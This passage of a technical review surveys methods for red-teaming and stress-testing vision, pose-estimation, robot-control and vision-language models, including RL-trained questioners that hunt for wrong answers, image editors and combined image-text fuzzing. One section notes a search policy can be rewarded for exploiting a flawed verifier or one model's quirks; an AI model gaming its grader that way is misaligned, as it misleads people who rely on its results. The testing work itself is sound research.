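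Q-DEG, a method from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), sorts test scenes by features taken from inside the examined model. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* applies it to models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The simulator has 25 parameters for object positions, camera, light and colours. For each scene, Q-DEG records the activity in the model's last hidden layer when the robot starts to move, reduces it to two numbers, and uses them to place the scene in a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Scenes that look alike to a person land in different cells if the model's internal response to them differs. This requires access to the model's internals, so Q-DEG in this form isn't a black-box method.

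CMA-ES generates new scenes and normally concentrates on the worst failures it has found. To stop it from staying there, Zhao and colleagues give each cell a threshold $t$ that starts at zero. A scene with failure rate $p$ scores $p - t$, and the threshold then rises a tenth of the way towards $p$ if $p$ is higher. For example, if the robot fails three attempts out of four in a new cell, the scene scores 0.75 and the threshold rises to 0.075. A second such scene in that cell scores 0.675, and a tenth scores about 0.29. By then, a scene with a failure rate of only one half scores higher in an untouched cell, at 0.5, so the search gradually shifts there. If the robot fails all four attempts, the team counts the scene's failure rate as zero, because the task may be impossible and because they want successful attempts for later training.

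One of Zhao and colleagues' baselines is CMA-ES with the same 25 parameters but no reward for variety, which is close to the experiment missing from PoseExaminer. They report that Q-DEG produced more diverse scenes than both this baseline and random sampling. This supports rewarding variety in general, but not PoseExaminer's distance term in particular, because Q-DEG measures variety by cells and has only one search policy at a time.

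### Meanings of "multi-agent"

Liu and colleagues call PoseExaminer a multi-agent reinforcement learning system. Its 320 agents all do the same job, and the model under test isn't one of them. In MADRID's title, "multi-agent" refers to the football team under test, and the search itself has no team of agents. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), the "multi-agent interaction" is between a model that asks questions about an image, the model under test, which answers them, and a third model that judges the answers.

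In the strict sense, multi-agent learning concerns agents whose actions affect one another's situation. The usual formal setting is the stochastic game, which Samvelyan and colleagues use to describe football. The next state depends on the actions of all the players, and each player receives its own reward, so a striker's best move depends on what the defender does.

In PoseExaminer, the image an agent gets and the examined model's error on it depend only on the 32 numbers that agent chose. According to the pseudocode, each agent also learns only from its own images. If one agent discovers that PARE fails on poses with raised arms, the others don't benefit, whereas the learners in P3S share a store of experience. The distance term is the only connection between PoseExaminer's agents, so when $\gamma = 0$ they are 320 separate searches.

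Even with the term, there is little for the agents to compete or negotiate over. If it measures the average distance to the others, then whenever an agent improves its own objective, it improves the following total by the same amount:

$$\Phi = \sum_{i} E(z_i) + \frac{\gamma}{n-1} \sum_{i<j} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert,$$

where $E(z_i)$ is the error that agent $i$ causes and $n$ is the number of agents. A single program could maximise this total directly, by adjusting all 320 × 32 = 10,240 numbers at once. "Population-based search" would be a more exact name for the method. "Multi-agent" is defensible in the loose sense that many learners run in parallel and affect one another's objectives, but in the released code, where the distance term is off, even that connection is gone.

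## From one failing image to a region of failures

A single failing image doesn't show whether the model also fails on similar images. If PARE misjudges one pose with a raised arm, the error might disappear when the arm drops by two degrees or persist through most of the arm's range. A failure region is a connected part of the parameter space where nearly every setting makes the model fail. A developer who knows the region can describe the weakness, generate more failing images from it, avoid using the model under those conditions, and compare the region's size with that of another model's failure region.

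In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) looked for regions of failures in SqueezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in images. They generated random street scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and recorded which ones the network got wrong. They then used decision trees and a related method to extract rules linking the scene settings to failures and successes. In one scenario the network failed on 34.7% of all scenes, but on 87.2% of those that matched a rule combining part of the map, a model of car and a short distance to it. In scenes on the other side of nearly the same line on the map, it succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% overall. The rules are useful for sampling and avoiding failures, but they don't explain why the location matters. Presumably something about the road or background there caused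 the errors.

This approach needs many failures in a random sample. The face networks failed on about one random pair in a thousand, so it makes more sense to start from a failure a search has already found and work outwards.

### Flood fill on a grid

Ruiz and colleagues adapted flood fill, the method behind the paint-bucket tool in drawing programs. They lay a grid over the parameter space around a known failure. With $n$ parameters, each grid point has $2n$ neighbours, one step up and one step down in each parameter. The program starts with a list of the known failure's neighbours and tests each one. If a neighbour's loss exceeds the threshold, the program adds that neighbour to the region and its untested neighbours to the list. The fill ends when the list is empty.

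Suppose a face has two parameters, shape and texture, and a loss above 0.5 is a failure. The table gives the loss at each grid point.

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 | Shape 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Texture 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Texture 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Texture 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The fill starts at the 0.8 and tests its four neighbours. Two of them fail, the 0.7 to the right and the 0.6 above. The 0.7 has one more failing neighbour, the 0.6 below it, and after that every new neighbour is safe. The fill has now tested ten points besides the first and found a region of four failures. It never reaches the 0.7 in the top right corner because safe settings separate that point from the region, so finding it would take another search.

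Ruiz and colleagues ran the method with two free parameters, the first shape and first texture parameters of the face. Each network had to match a frontal view with a neutral expression to a profile with an open jaw. They also tested a full grid and plotted the cosine similarity as a landscape over the two parameters. Only the CBAM-ResNet50 trained with ArcFace had a failure region. The other networks stayed above their thresholds everywhere, MobileNet by the widest margin, although all the networks had scored between 98.85% and 99.1% on LFW. Ruiz and colleagues don't have a tested explanation for the difference.

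The other networks may still be unsafe, since varying two parameters covers only a thin slice of the space. The search over 62 parameters found failures in all of these networks, most often in one that had no failure region in the slice.

The experiment also gives limited support to the team's hypothesis that failures usually lie in connected regions, because if the loss changes smoothly with the settings, every failure clearly above the threshold has failing neighbours on a fine enough grid. Measuring how far the region extends would be more useful.

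Flood fill is impractical in 62 dimensions. Each point has only 124 neighbours, but the region itself has too many points to test. If it were two grid values wide in every parameter, it would contain $2^{62}$, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, points. At a thousand pairs a second, testing them all would take about 146 million years. Ruiz and colleagues call a higher-dimensional grid search "time consuming". They suggest a faster check for areas where their search rarely found failures, such as faces with average values of the third and fourth shape parameters. A tester could confine the search to such an area and run it many times. If few runs found a failure, that would suggest the area is mostly safe.

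### Growing a box

A box is a much shorter description than a list of points, because it needs only a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) grew boxes in a space with two parameters, the camera's height and its direction around an object. A box expands while the classifier's score $f$ is high at its edges and stops when the score just outside is low. They mainly looked for boxes in which the classifier keeps recognising the object, but the same procedure finds failure regions if $f$ is replaced by $1 - f$.

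ResNet50's boxes covered 16.79% of the space on average and InceptionV3's covered 7.92%, although InceptionV3 makes slightly fewer errors on ImageNet photographs. The comparison may favour ResNet50, because Hamdi and Ghanem kept only objects on which a ResNet had a high enough average score. The method tests only the corners of a box, so it can miss "traps", their term for small failing areas in the middle of a region that the classifier otherwise handles confidently. They found these traps by testing a full grid of about 4,000 views per object.

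The number of corners doubles with each parameter. Two parameters give four corners, but the 63 joint angles of a body give 9.2 × 10¹⁸. PoseExaminer therefore changes one joint at a time. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the second phase starts with a box of zero width at the failing pose and a step of 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a joint, working from parent to child (the shoulder before the elbow, for example), and either the upper or the lower limits of its three rotation angles.
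2. Draw random poses in which these three angles lie just beyond the current limits, varying only this joint.
3. Render the poses and find the lowest error among them. If it is above 90 mm and the pose is physically possible, move the limits outwards by one step.
4. Set the size of the next step.

Working from parent to child makes sense because turning the shoulder moves the whole arm, while turning the wrist moves only the hand. The rule for the next step, in radians, is

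$$\delta = \min\big(0.001\,(e - 90) + 0.005,\; 0.05\big),$$

where $e$ is the lowest error in millimetres. If even the best estimate is off by 135 mm or more, the box keeps growing by the full 2.9 degrees. At 100 mm the step is 0.015 radians, less than one degree, so the box approaches its edge slowly.

### Region size and the two boundary checks

For box $i$, let $\phi_{up}^i$ and $\phi_{low}^i$ list how far it extends above and below the starting pose on each of the 63 axes. Their sum gives the width on each axis. Liu and colleagues define the region size as the average length of these lists of widths:

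$$\text{region size} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi_{up}^i + \phi_{low}^i \rVert_2 .$$

The result is in radians, but it is hard to picture because it combines 63 axes. Dividing by $\sqrt{63}$ gives a typical width per axis. For PARE this is 3.948 / 7.94 = 0.497 radians, or about 28 degrees.

To check the size of the boxes, the team drew 200 random poses from each. The share of poses with an error below 90 mm shows whether the boxes are too large. The lowest error shows whether they are too small, because a box that reaches the edge of a failure region should contain errors close to this threshold.

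| Examined model | Region size (radians) | Typical width per joint axis | Non-failing samples | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMR | 8.521 | 61° | 0.4% | 83.6 mm |
| SPIN | 5.417 | 39° | 0.9% | 84.1 mm |
| HMR-EFT | 4.675 | 34° | 1.2% | 81.8 mm |
| PARE | 3.948 | 28° | 1.3% | 81.8 mm |

These regions are wide enough that all 21 joints can vary at once, by about 28 degrees on a typical axis, and PARE still fails on nearly every sampled pose. A small occluder enlarges them, raising the region size to 5.522 for PARE and 7.745 for HMR-EFT.

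The size of the region also depends on the joint limits the tester sets. Liu and colleagues measured a region size of only 1.738 for PARE, or about 13 degrees per axis, when they used the narrowest of the joint ranges taken from AMASS. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same joint limits.

The lowest error is the weaker of the two checks because a box can touch the edge of the failure region on one side and still have room to grow on the other 125. Some boxes may also have stopped growing early because the agent ran out of iterations. An agent gets at most 600 iterations, up to 300 of them in the first phase. If the second phase has 300 and divides them evenly among the 21 joints and two directions, each limit can move about seven times, which allows a width of at most 41 degrees. SPIN's typical width is just below that. HMR's is well above it, perhaps because the search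 found HMR's failures quickly and had more iterations left for growing the boxes.

A larger uncertainty is whether $n$ in the formula, which the paper defines only as the number of agents, includes agents that found no failure and so have boxes of zero width. If it does, the boxes around actual failures are larger on average than the sizes in the table. Dividing each region size by the agents' success rate against that model gives 5.24 for PARE, 5.56 for HMR-EFT, 5.70 for SPIN and 8.74 for HMR. The first three would then be almost equal, and their order in the table would mostly reflect how many agents succeeded. Training PARE further on its failures reduced its region size from 3.948 to 2.953, but it also reduced the agents' success rate from 75.3% to 48.4%, so under this reading the average size of the remaining regions would have risen from 5.24 to 6.10.

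### Diagonal strips and untested corners

Boxes fit poorly when failures depend on a combination of two parameters. Suppose the hand is in front of the face whenever two joint angles, each on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by less than 0.1, and the model fails on exactly those poses. The failures form a diagonal strip that covers 19% of the square of possible angle pairs.

If a search starts in the middle, at (0.5, 0.5), and changes one angle at a time, it finds that the model fails while that angle is between 0.4 and 0.6. The box with these limits contains only 16% of the strip, and a quarter of the box is safe, because the model succeeds when one angle is near 0.6 and the other is near 0.4. The largest box without any safe settings is 0.1 wide on each side and contains 5% of the strip. The only box that contains the whole strip is the entire square, and 81% of the square is safe. Flood fill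 would trace the strip correctly if the grid were fine enough.

The share of non-failing samples helps test for this problem because the samples vary all the joints together, while the growth procedure varies one at a time. In PoseExaminer, about 1% of samples don't fail, which suggests that its boxes don't cut across narrow strips of failures, though each box could still cover only a small part of a long strip.

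Random samples are much less informative about the corners of a box than about the box as a whole. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) examined 24 regions in which changes to the rotation, size and slant of handwritten digits caused a classifier to fail. On average, the classifier failed on 95.5% of the settings sampled from a region. The team then tested a small box in the corner nearest the original image, a tenth as wide as the region on each axis. In 14 of the 24 regions, the classifier failed on fewer than half of the settings in this corner, and in nine of those 14 it failed on none.

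With three parameters, such a corner takes up a thousandth of the region, so it barely affects the average. With 63 parameters, it takes up one part in 10⁶³. Liu and colleagues increased their sample from 200 to 5,000 poses per region, and the non-failing share hardly changed (1.30% and 1.32%), but neither sample was large enough to reach a particular corner. Missing a safe corner matters little to someone who wants to generate failing poses at random from the box, but it matters if people's real movements are concentrated in that corner or if a developer claims that every pose in the box fails.

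Dimitrov and colleagues can support that stronger claim for small networks. They start with a large box around many known failures and shrink it until a verifier proves that every setting inside fails. The verifier is a program that bounds the network's outputs for the whole box at once. For changes to pixel brightness, they can also use sloping boundaries, which fit triangular and diagonal regions better. But the verifier needs the network's weights, and the method doesn't yet scale to ImageNet classifiers. Their largest network had about 62,000 neurons.

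Another useful check is to compare settings near a failure with settings near an ordinary case. Shi and colleagues did this in their work on world models, testing new starting conditions close to the worst ones they had found and others close to middling and random ones. Errors were higher near the worst conditions, which suggests that the search had found persistent weaknesses rather than isolated bad results. Liu and colleagues report no comparable test with boxes of the same size around random poses.

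### Overlapping boxes

Two agents can also find different parts of the same region. Suppose one agent's box covers elbow angles from 20 to 60 degrees and shoulder angles from 10 to 50, and another's covers elbow angles from 40 to 80 and shoulder angles from 30 to 70. A quarter of each box overlaps the other, and if nearly every setting in both is a failure, they belong to one connected region. Both agents still count as successes in the success rate, and the region size is the average of the two boxes, as if they were separate regions.

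Shared volume is a misleading measure of overlap in 63 dimensions, because two boxes that overlap by half on every axis share only $2^{-63}$ of their volume but still form one region. The right test is whether their ranges overlap on all 63 axes. PARE's 241 successful agents make 28,920 pairs, so a computer could check every pair in seconds and group the boxes that overlap.

The number of groups could still be too high, because separate boxes may lie along the same diagonal strip. A tester could render 20 poses on a straight line between each pair of boxes and check whether the errors stay above the threshold. That would take about 580,000 images, far fewer than the 4.8 million that the first phase can use. A line of failures would be good evidence that two boxes belong to the same region. A pose with an error below the threshold wouldn't prove that the boxes are in separate regions, since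 a single region could curve around that pose.

### Directions in a latent space

Some methods look for a direction in which a model's performance gets worse, rather than for the limits of a region. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) does this with StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates images. Its latent space is the set of internal numbers that control the picture. The paper uses a version of this space in which single numbers often correspond to visible features, such as the thickness or slant of a stroke.

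They trained the generator and a classifier on handwritten digits, half of them blurred and noisy. For each latent number $s_j$, they then measured how much the classifier's score for the true class $y$ changes when that number changes slightly, and averaged the result over many images:

$$d_j = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{\partial\, C_y(G(s))}{\partial s_j}\right],$$

where $G$ is the generator and $C_y$ is the score. The numbers with the strongest effect are the directions of degradation, and the sign of $d_j$ shows which way to move. The average can hide some weaknesses. If very thin and very thick strokes both cause errors, their effects may cancel out. The method also needs the derivatives of the classifier, so it doesn't work on a black box.

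Starting from an average image of a digit, the team moved along one direction at a time until the score for the true class fell to 0.50. In one example with ten directions, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid parts of it and one made it fainter. The directions also allow comparisons between models. As images moved away from the centre of the well-classified ones, accuracy fell faster for a classifier trained only on clean digits than for one also trained on corrupted digits. For the second classifier, 3 and 9 were harder than 0 and 7.

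Some of these results aren't failures as defined earlier, because the correct answer may have changed. Le Coz and colleagues found that several directions turned a 3 into an 8, a 1 or a 5, so a classifier may be right to stop answering "3" at that point.

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by starting from real, labelled images. The researchers embed each image with CLIP, then train a linear classifier to separate the images the examined model got right from those it got wrong. The failure direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. The method requires the examined model's answers but not its weights.

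In one test, the researchers trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using data with too few older women and younger men. These two groups made up 33% of the images used to check the method, but 89% of those it flagged as likely errors. CLIP places text in the same space as images, so the researchers could look for the caption that best matched a direction in that space. In another test, they took 20 groups of training images and removed most images of one kind of object from each, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. The caption for the underrepresented kind ranked first in 80% of the groups. The method needs many mistakes to learn from, so on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the researchers switched to a weaker model because the original was 93% accurate and made too few errors.

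A direction can describe some failures that a box can't. If a model fails whenever two parameters add up to more than 1, one sloping boundary separates all the failures from the safe settings. But a single direction can't isolate the diagonal strip, because the strip has safe settings on both sides.

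## Searching with questions instead of rendered scenes

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and replies in words, so a search for its failures can change the question as well as the image. Knowing the right answer is difficult, because a renderer's settings include the correct pose or class, but a freely worded question about a photograph comes with no answer to check against.

The problem doesn't arise if every question is about a simulator setting. Sorokin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, rendered the inside of a car and asked fixed questions, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt and which way the baby seat faced. A genetic algorithm changed the scenes. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat got at least one answer wrong in 88.2% of the algorithm's scenes and in 71.7% of random ones. The gap was proportionally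 wider for serious failures, in which the model lost at least a fifth of a weighted score. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed this way on 15.2% of the algorithm's scenes and 1.5% of random ones. But the questions in such a test can only cover what its designers modeled.

### Questioner, answerer and verifier

In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, a model writes the questions and the photographs stay as they are. The system consists of three vision-language models:

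- The questioner is the search agent. It receives a photograph and writes questions about it, and it is the only one of the three that learns.
- The answerer is the examined model. Its weights stay frozen.
- The verifier receives the photograph, the questions and the answers. It judges whether each question is valid and whether each answer is right.

A valid question must be grammatical, ask one self-contained thing, need information from the image and have an unambiguous answer. "What colour are bananas?" is invalid because people can answer it without the image, and "Is this a nice kitchen?" is invalid because it has no unambiguous answer. These rules replace the requirement that the correct answer be clear to a person, but a model now judges whether the answer is clear.

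### The reward for one question

Let $V$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the question and 0 if it doesn't, and let $C$ be 1 if the answerer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reward is

$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{sem}} + \delta_{\text{lex}})\,V\,(1 - C) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1 - V),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are fixed weights. The first part is positive only for a valid question with a wrong answer. The second part is a penalty for invalid questions.

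The two $\delta$ terms reward variety. The semantic term compares the new question $q$ with the questions $q'$ that the answerer has already got wrong on the same photograph. A small language model turns each question into an embedding $e$, and the closest earlier question sets the score:

$$\delta_{\text{sem}} = 1 - \max_{q'} \cos\big(e(q),\, e(q')\big).$$

The lexical term looks at how the question begins. If $n$ questions in a record covering the whole dataset start with the same two words, then

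$$\delta_{\text{lex}} = \frac{1}{1 + n}.$$

For example, weights of $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ keep the variety score and the penalty between 0 and 1, the range the paper describes. The questioner writes "How many forks are on the table?" and the answerer miscounts. The closest earlier failure on this photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.6, so $\delta_{\text{sem}} = 0.4$. Three earlier questions began with "How many", so $\delta_{\text{lex}} = 0.25$. The reward is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.25) = 0.325. A correct count would have earned 0. An invalid question, such as "Is the cook proud of the meal?", earns −1 whatever the answerer replies.

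The value of an opening drops quickly with use. The same question would have earned 0.70 if no earlier question had begun with "How many", and about 0.20 if 999 had.

The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of several outputs that the questioner writes for the same photograph. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four outputs, each containing one question, earn 0.325, 0, 0 and −1. Their standardised scores are 0.99, 0.34, 0.34 and −1.67. The two questions that the answerer got right become more likely because the invalid question pulls the average below their reward of 0. A questioner that writes many invalid questions early in training therefore learns to write valid questions as well as hard ones.

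### Results on 1,000 photographs

The researchers drew 1,000 photographs at random from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen family with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters acted as the verifier during training. For the final scores, they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash instead, so that the questions weren't graded by the same model used to train the questioner.

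In the main experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-3B served as both questioner and answerer. After training, 83.4% of the questions were valid, and the answerer got 47.6% of the valid ones wrong. The best method without reinforcement learning was ConMe, which prompts a model to write a second round of questions after seeing the answers to the first. It reached 39.9%. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the questioner on its own successful questions, reached 38.4%, and an untrained questioner reached 32.2%.

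To measure breadth, the team had a model list the skills each valid question requires, such as counting or reading a sign, and then merged similar entries into one list for all the methods. The trained questioner's questions covered 126 skills, compared with 109 for the untrained one. The paper's conclusion mistakenly describes this as 16% more "failures", but the counts include skills from questions the answerer got right. At the rates the paper reports, valid failures rose by 47%, from about 27 per 100 questions with the untrained questioner to about 40 with the trained one.

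The skill count also tends to be higher for methods that write more questions, because it includes a skill only if more than 20 questions call on it. The count was 78 when the questioner wrote one question per photograph instead of two, and 137 when it wrote four. Reinforcement learning's lead over other methods also depends on the models. With a 7-billion-weight questioner and the two larger answerers, expert iteration covered slightly more skills than reinforcement learning (107 against 96, and 105 against 104), although expert iteration caused far fewer errors.

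Early in training, the questions were short and named objects directly. Later questions identified an object by its position or texture, so the answerer had to work out which object it was before answering. One was about the traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign above it. The researchers present such questions as a finer test of understanding, but a question with several nested conditions fits poorly with their own rule that each question should be about one simple thing, and a person might have to read it twice.

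### Repeated use of one failure

The researchers then retrained the questioner with parts of the reward removed. In the last column of the table, a low number means that most questions begin with the same few pairs of words.

| Reward | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills | Variety of openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variety terms | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 | 0.16 |
| Semantic term only | 87.2% | 56.5% | 118 | 0.19 |
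| Both variety terms | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 | 0.53 |
| Both variety terms, no penalty for invalid questions | 75.8% | 47.5% | 123 | 0.56 |

Without the variety terms, the answerer got two thirds of the valid questions wrong, the highest rate in the table. But the questioner kept probing one weak spot with a single template, such as "How many ...". A tester who compared searches by failure rate alone would choose this one. The variety terms serve the same purpose as the distance term in PoseExaminer, and here the researchers tested removing them.

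The semantic term wasn't enough by itself, because the questioner could satisfy it by asking for counts of different objects. "How many forks are there?" and "How many windows are there?" differ in meaning, but both ask for a count. The number of skills covered also doesn't measure this repetition well. The repetitive questioner still covered 108 skills, about as many as the untrained one, since counting questions can involve forks, windows, reflections or people behind a fence, and each adds different skills to the list.

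The number of opening words compared by the lexical term also matters. When it compared only the first word, the failure rate was 64.0% and the variety of openings was only 0.16. With four words, the failure rate was 53.8% and the variety was 0.32. The researchers think a four-word opening is so specific that it makes the reward hard to learn from. A simpler explanation is that "How many red cars" and "How many blue cars" then count as different openings, so questions can follow the same template again without counting as repeats. Two words gave the most variety, but the researchers also measured variety by the first two words, so that setting had an advantage.

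### Failures that persist in larger models

The team trained a new questioner for each answerer. With a 3-billion-parameter questioner, the failure rate was 47.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 44.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 29.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A 7-billion-parameter questioner raised these rates to 51.3%, 54.3% and 39.0%. The relative increase was largest for Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest answerer, so a low failure rate may partly reflect a weak questioner.

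Some skills improved much more than others. The next table gives the share of valid questions answered wrongly with the smaller questioner.

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Detecting labels | 61.9% | 49.4% | 43.1% |
| Reading text | 55.0% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Judging what is next to what | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
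| Spotting fine differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |

Signs, logos and labels stayed hard for all three models, while spatial relations and fine differences became much easier for the newest, Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers conclude that more capacity alone doesn't fix the persistent failures. That conclusion is too broad, because they compared only models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are much larger. Qwen3-VL-8B also belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so its gains may come from better training rather than its slightly larger size.

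The persistent skills mostly involve reading or recognising small printed marks. In an ordinary street photograph, some of that print may be too small or blurred for anyone to read. The verifier is supposed to reject questions about illegible print, but it must first detect that the print is illegible, and it may have the same trouble with small print as the answerer.

### Fuzzing with 24 abilities and eight question styles

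*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds variety into the set-up rather than the reward. It is named after fuzz testing, which finds software bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs. The paper lists 24 abilities, such as recognising colours, counting and understanding signs, and defines eight "roles", or ways to make a test harder. These include rewording the question, adding a negation or a similar logical twist, adding a misleading hint, posing a hypothetical, and slightly altering the photograph, for instance by flipping it. In the evaluation, the questioner writes one question for every ability on each photograph, so it can't ask only about counting.

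To train the questioner, it is given one photograph and one ability to test, and it writes several questions in different roles. The examined model answers them, and a judge scores each question 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right and −1 if the photograph doesn't contain the answer. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring questions form a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the questioner more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second. Since both questions concern the same photograph and ability, the questioner learns mostly which roles and wording cause errors.

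Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the questioner, generated questions to test Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Over four rounds of training, the tested model's accuracy dropped from 86.6% to 65.5%. People judged 7.8% of the final questioner's questions to be unanswerable.

Xu and colleagues also report that the trained questioner fooled GPT-4o 34.47% of the time. That number almost certainly belongs to Qwen2.5-VL-32B, because it is exactly the error rate implied by that model's accuracy of 65.53%. Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 83.86% on questions from the same questioner, which is an error rate of about 16%. Two newer open models did worse, with error rates of 26% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 33% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. Training beyond the fourth round kept increasing the errors of the model under attack, but the questions stopped getting harder for other models and sometimes became easier, apparently because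 the questioner was learning to exploit quirks of one model.

The questions revealed several recurring weaknesses. Accuracy fell sharply when the correct count was above five, and models said "yes" too often to some yes/no questions. Changing "closer to you" to "closer to the camera" could change a model's answer. Models also failed when asked how many cars there would be if 20 more joined those in the picture. That question requires addition as well as counting, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model miscounted the cars. A search that can change the wording can test language or arithmetic instead of vision.

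Requiring a question for each ability also doesn't prevent repetition within an ability. The training favours whichever role causes the most errors, so the questioner could end up using one trick for counting and another for colour. The team measured variety as the share of questions about a photograph that aren't duplicates. This was 91.5%, but a template reused with a new noun would probably count as a new question.

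### Errors by the verifier

Both systems depend on a judge that can be wrong, and the more accurate the tested model is, the larger the share of reported failures that are false. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 valid questions correctly, and the judge is wrong about one answer in ten. It will flag 9 of the 10 real failures but also 9 of the 90 correct answers, so half of the reported failures will be false.

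A learning search can make this worse. If a certain kind of question makes the verifier reject correct answers, the questioner is rewarded for asking it and will ask it more often. The opposite error, accepting wrong answers, hides weaknesses. If the verifier misreads a sign in the same way as the answerer, it accepts the wrong answer, and the questioner gets no reward for asking about signs. Shared errors are more likely when the verifier and answerer come from the same model family, as in the Qwen experiments.

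*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* checked its final scores by having five crowd workers judge each item in a sample of the material Gemini had judged. The workers agreed with Gemini on 80% of the judgments about validity and 75% of those about wrong answers, which the paper calls strong agreement. But if Gemini and the workers each marked about half the answers wrong at random, they would agree half the time, so 75% is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

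The failure rate of 47.6% could still be about right if Gemini wrongly rejected answers about as often as it wrongly accepted them. If all the disagreements went one way, a sample with that failure rate would have a true rate of 23% or 73%. The lead over ConMe is less than 8 percentage points, so it holds only if Gemini's errors affected both methods about equally. That is uncertain, because only one of the two questioners had trained against an automatic verifier. Using a different company's model for the final scores reduces this risk, but two verifiers can still make errors on the same questions.

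Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge each answer five times. They accepted its verdict only if at least four of the five judgments agreed and each of those had a stated confidence of 90% or more. Otherwise, a person decided. GPT-4o matched human annotators on 88.1% of the cases that passed this test and 61.1% of the rest. A fully automatic version would have to rely on these less reliable judgments for the hardest questions, which are the ones the search is designed to find.

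*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tests a judge by inserting a clear error into a good answer and checking whether the judge's score goes down. A team could run the same test on its verifier before training a questioner against it.

### Changing the picture and the question together

A questioner limited to 1,000 COCO photographs can't find a failure that occurs only at dusk or from above unless one of those photographs was taken under those conditions. It also can't change the light on a sign to see when the answerer starts to misread it. It produces a list of hard questions about particular pictures, without the boundaries that PoseExaminer measured around a failing pose.

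*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the questioner's approach by keeping the question fixed and training an image editor to change the picture until the model answers wrongly. The main aim is to produce material for making the model more robust. The correct answer must stay the same, so the editor gets no reward if it visibly changes the objects in the question. A valid edit gets a reward of 0.2, or 1.0 if the model then answers wrongly twice in a row. Without preliminary training, the editor tended to add another copy of the object in the question, such as a second bicycle when the question asked where the bicycle was. The check on the original objects wouldn't catch this, because the first bicycle hasn't changed.

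In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) change both the picture and the text. They start with a picture and a text that have a known correct answer, which the model gives. One program makes variants of the picture by swapping its most common visual patterns for others, which shifts colours and textures, and another rewords the text. They test each change alone and then test pairs of changes, beginning with pairs in which the model answered correctly under each change alone. That order raised the number of failures found by about 17%. The search uses earlier results to order later tests but doesn't train a policy.

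A failure counts as joint only if the model is right on the original, right when only the picture changes, right when only the text changes, and wrong when both change. In one case, the model had to decide whether a caption about two women playing tennis on a blue court matched a photograph. It accepted the caption when only the court's shade and texture changed, and also when only the wording changed, with "women" becoming "females" and a few other edits. With both changes, it rejected the caption although the caption was still true, an error that testing pictures and wording separately would have missed.

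Such a failure doesn't have to come from a special interaction between image and text. Each change may simply push the model part of the way towards a wrong answer. Duan and colleagues separate the two cases by the margin $\eta$, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. If the changes simply add up, the margin with both should be

$$\tilde{\eta} = \eta_{\text{image}} + \eta_{\text{text}} - \eta_{\text{original}}.$$

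Suppose the original margin is 2.0, and it falls to 1.2 with the new picture alone and 0.9 with the new text alone. The predicted margin with both changes is 1.2 + 0.9 − 2.0 = 0.1, which is above zero, so a wrong answer would suggest an interaction. If the new text alone had lowered the margin to 0.5, the prediction would be −0.3, and adding the two separate effects would be enough to explain the failure. The team classified only 16.5% of the joint failures it could classify as interactions.

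VLTest found between 91 and 197 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests across six pairings of task and model. It found between 112 and 250 on general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are counts of failing inputs, many of which may come from the same fault.

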